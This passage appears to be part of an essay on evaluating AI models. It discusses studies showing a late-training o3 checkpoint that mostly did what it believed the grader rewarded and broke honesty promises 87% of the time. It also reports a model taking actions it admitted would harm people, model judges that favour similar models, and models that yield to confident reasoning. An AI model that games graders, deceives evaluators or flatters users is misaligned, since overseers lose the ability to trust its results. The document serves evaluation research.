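The main argument seems right and doesn't depend on the audit, but it limits the claims the evidence supports more than it limits expert ratings as a method. If experts rate answers from the finished product's logs, the test already includes the software and its current users. The ratings stop being good evidence when the developer rewrites the instructions, or when a chatbot built for adults attracts teenagers.

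A harder problem is a model that behaves well because it expects someone to grade it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one give the same answers. If 98% of either model's answers would be accepted, that rate can't help a developer tell which model it has.

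To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. If the model acted on the leadership's preferences, the first copy should have been more honest.

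| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted. With an honest grader, it broke its promise 9% of the time, a rate that would have looked reassuring to a panel of experts. When it believed that the grader preferred something else, it broke its promise 87% of the time.

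These were intermediate versions of o3 from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model. The size of the effect also varied between tasks. The documents may have made honesty more prominent, since both copies of the early version broke promises less often after reading them. But this affects both columns, so the difference between them is still informative. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

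An expert panel is also a grader, and if a model has learned to work out what graders want, a clear and consistent rubric probably makes that easier. This is a reason to test the model where pleasing the grader and doing the job well require different answers, but not to use a vague rubric, which would make the ratings impossible to interpret. Asking the model about right and wrong can't replace such tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), produced for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in a test, an Anthropic model often took actions that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

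### Errors that models and judges share

An automated judge allows a much larger sample, such as 100,000 answers, but it can't find failures that it is unable to detect. It may also have learned the same falsehoods as the model it is judging.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts kappa to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Ordinary kappa doesn't work well for this, because two accurate models agree simply by both being right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 64% of questions. On the 4% where both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option a third of the time. They therefore agree on 65.3% of questions. If each letter is correct equally often, Cohen's p_e is 0.25 and kappa is 0.54, even though the models' mistakes are unrelated.

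Goel and colleagues' measure, called CAPA, keeps kappa's formula but uses that 65.3% as the chance agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected from accuracy) / (1 − agreement expected from accuracy)

CAPA is 0 for these two models. If they agreed on 80% of questions, CAPA would be (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42, while Cohen's kappa would be 0.73. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

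The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained significant for every judge.

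In one case, a large Qwen model acting as judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge overrated both and ranked the weaker model higher.

This result doesn't require favoritism, although Goel and colleagues compare it to interviewers favoring candidates like themselves. A judge that believes a wrong answer is correct will accept it from any model, and similar models give that answer more often. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because the judges rated written answers while the accuracy figures came from the multiple-choice version. The result is still just as worrying, since a developer needs the judge to catch the errors it shares with the model.

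Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The models they tested date from 2024 and earlier, so the trend may have changed. If it has continued, choosing a judge from another company gives less protection than it seems to.

Judges may also share some of the weaknesses of human raters. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models gave way more often when a user's objection to their answer included more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. They were still less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. But if a detailed, confident argument persuades both the experts and the judge, their agreement will count in the judge's favor in a validation study.

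A developer can check for shared errors by giving the panel and the judge answers with known mistakes. Suppose 40 answers each contain a planted error, and the panel and the judge each miss ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss only two or three of the same errors, and the judge would catch most of those the panel missed. If they miss eight of the same errors, the judge catches only two of the ten the panel missed. The kappa between them on these 40 answers would then be 0.73, and a high kappa is a bad sign here. The planted errors should come from real mistakes that models have made, because errors invented by the researcher may be easier to spot.
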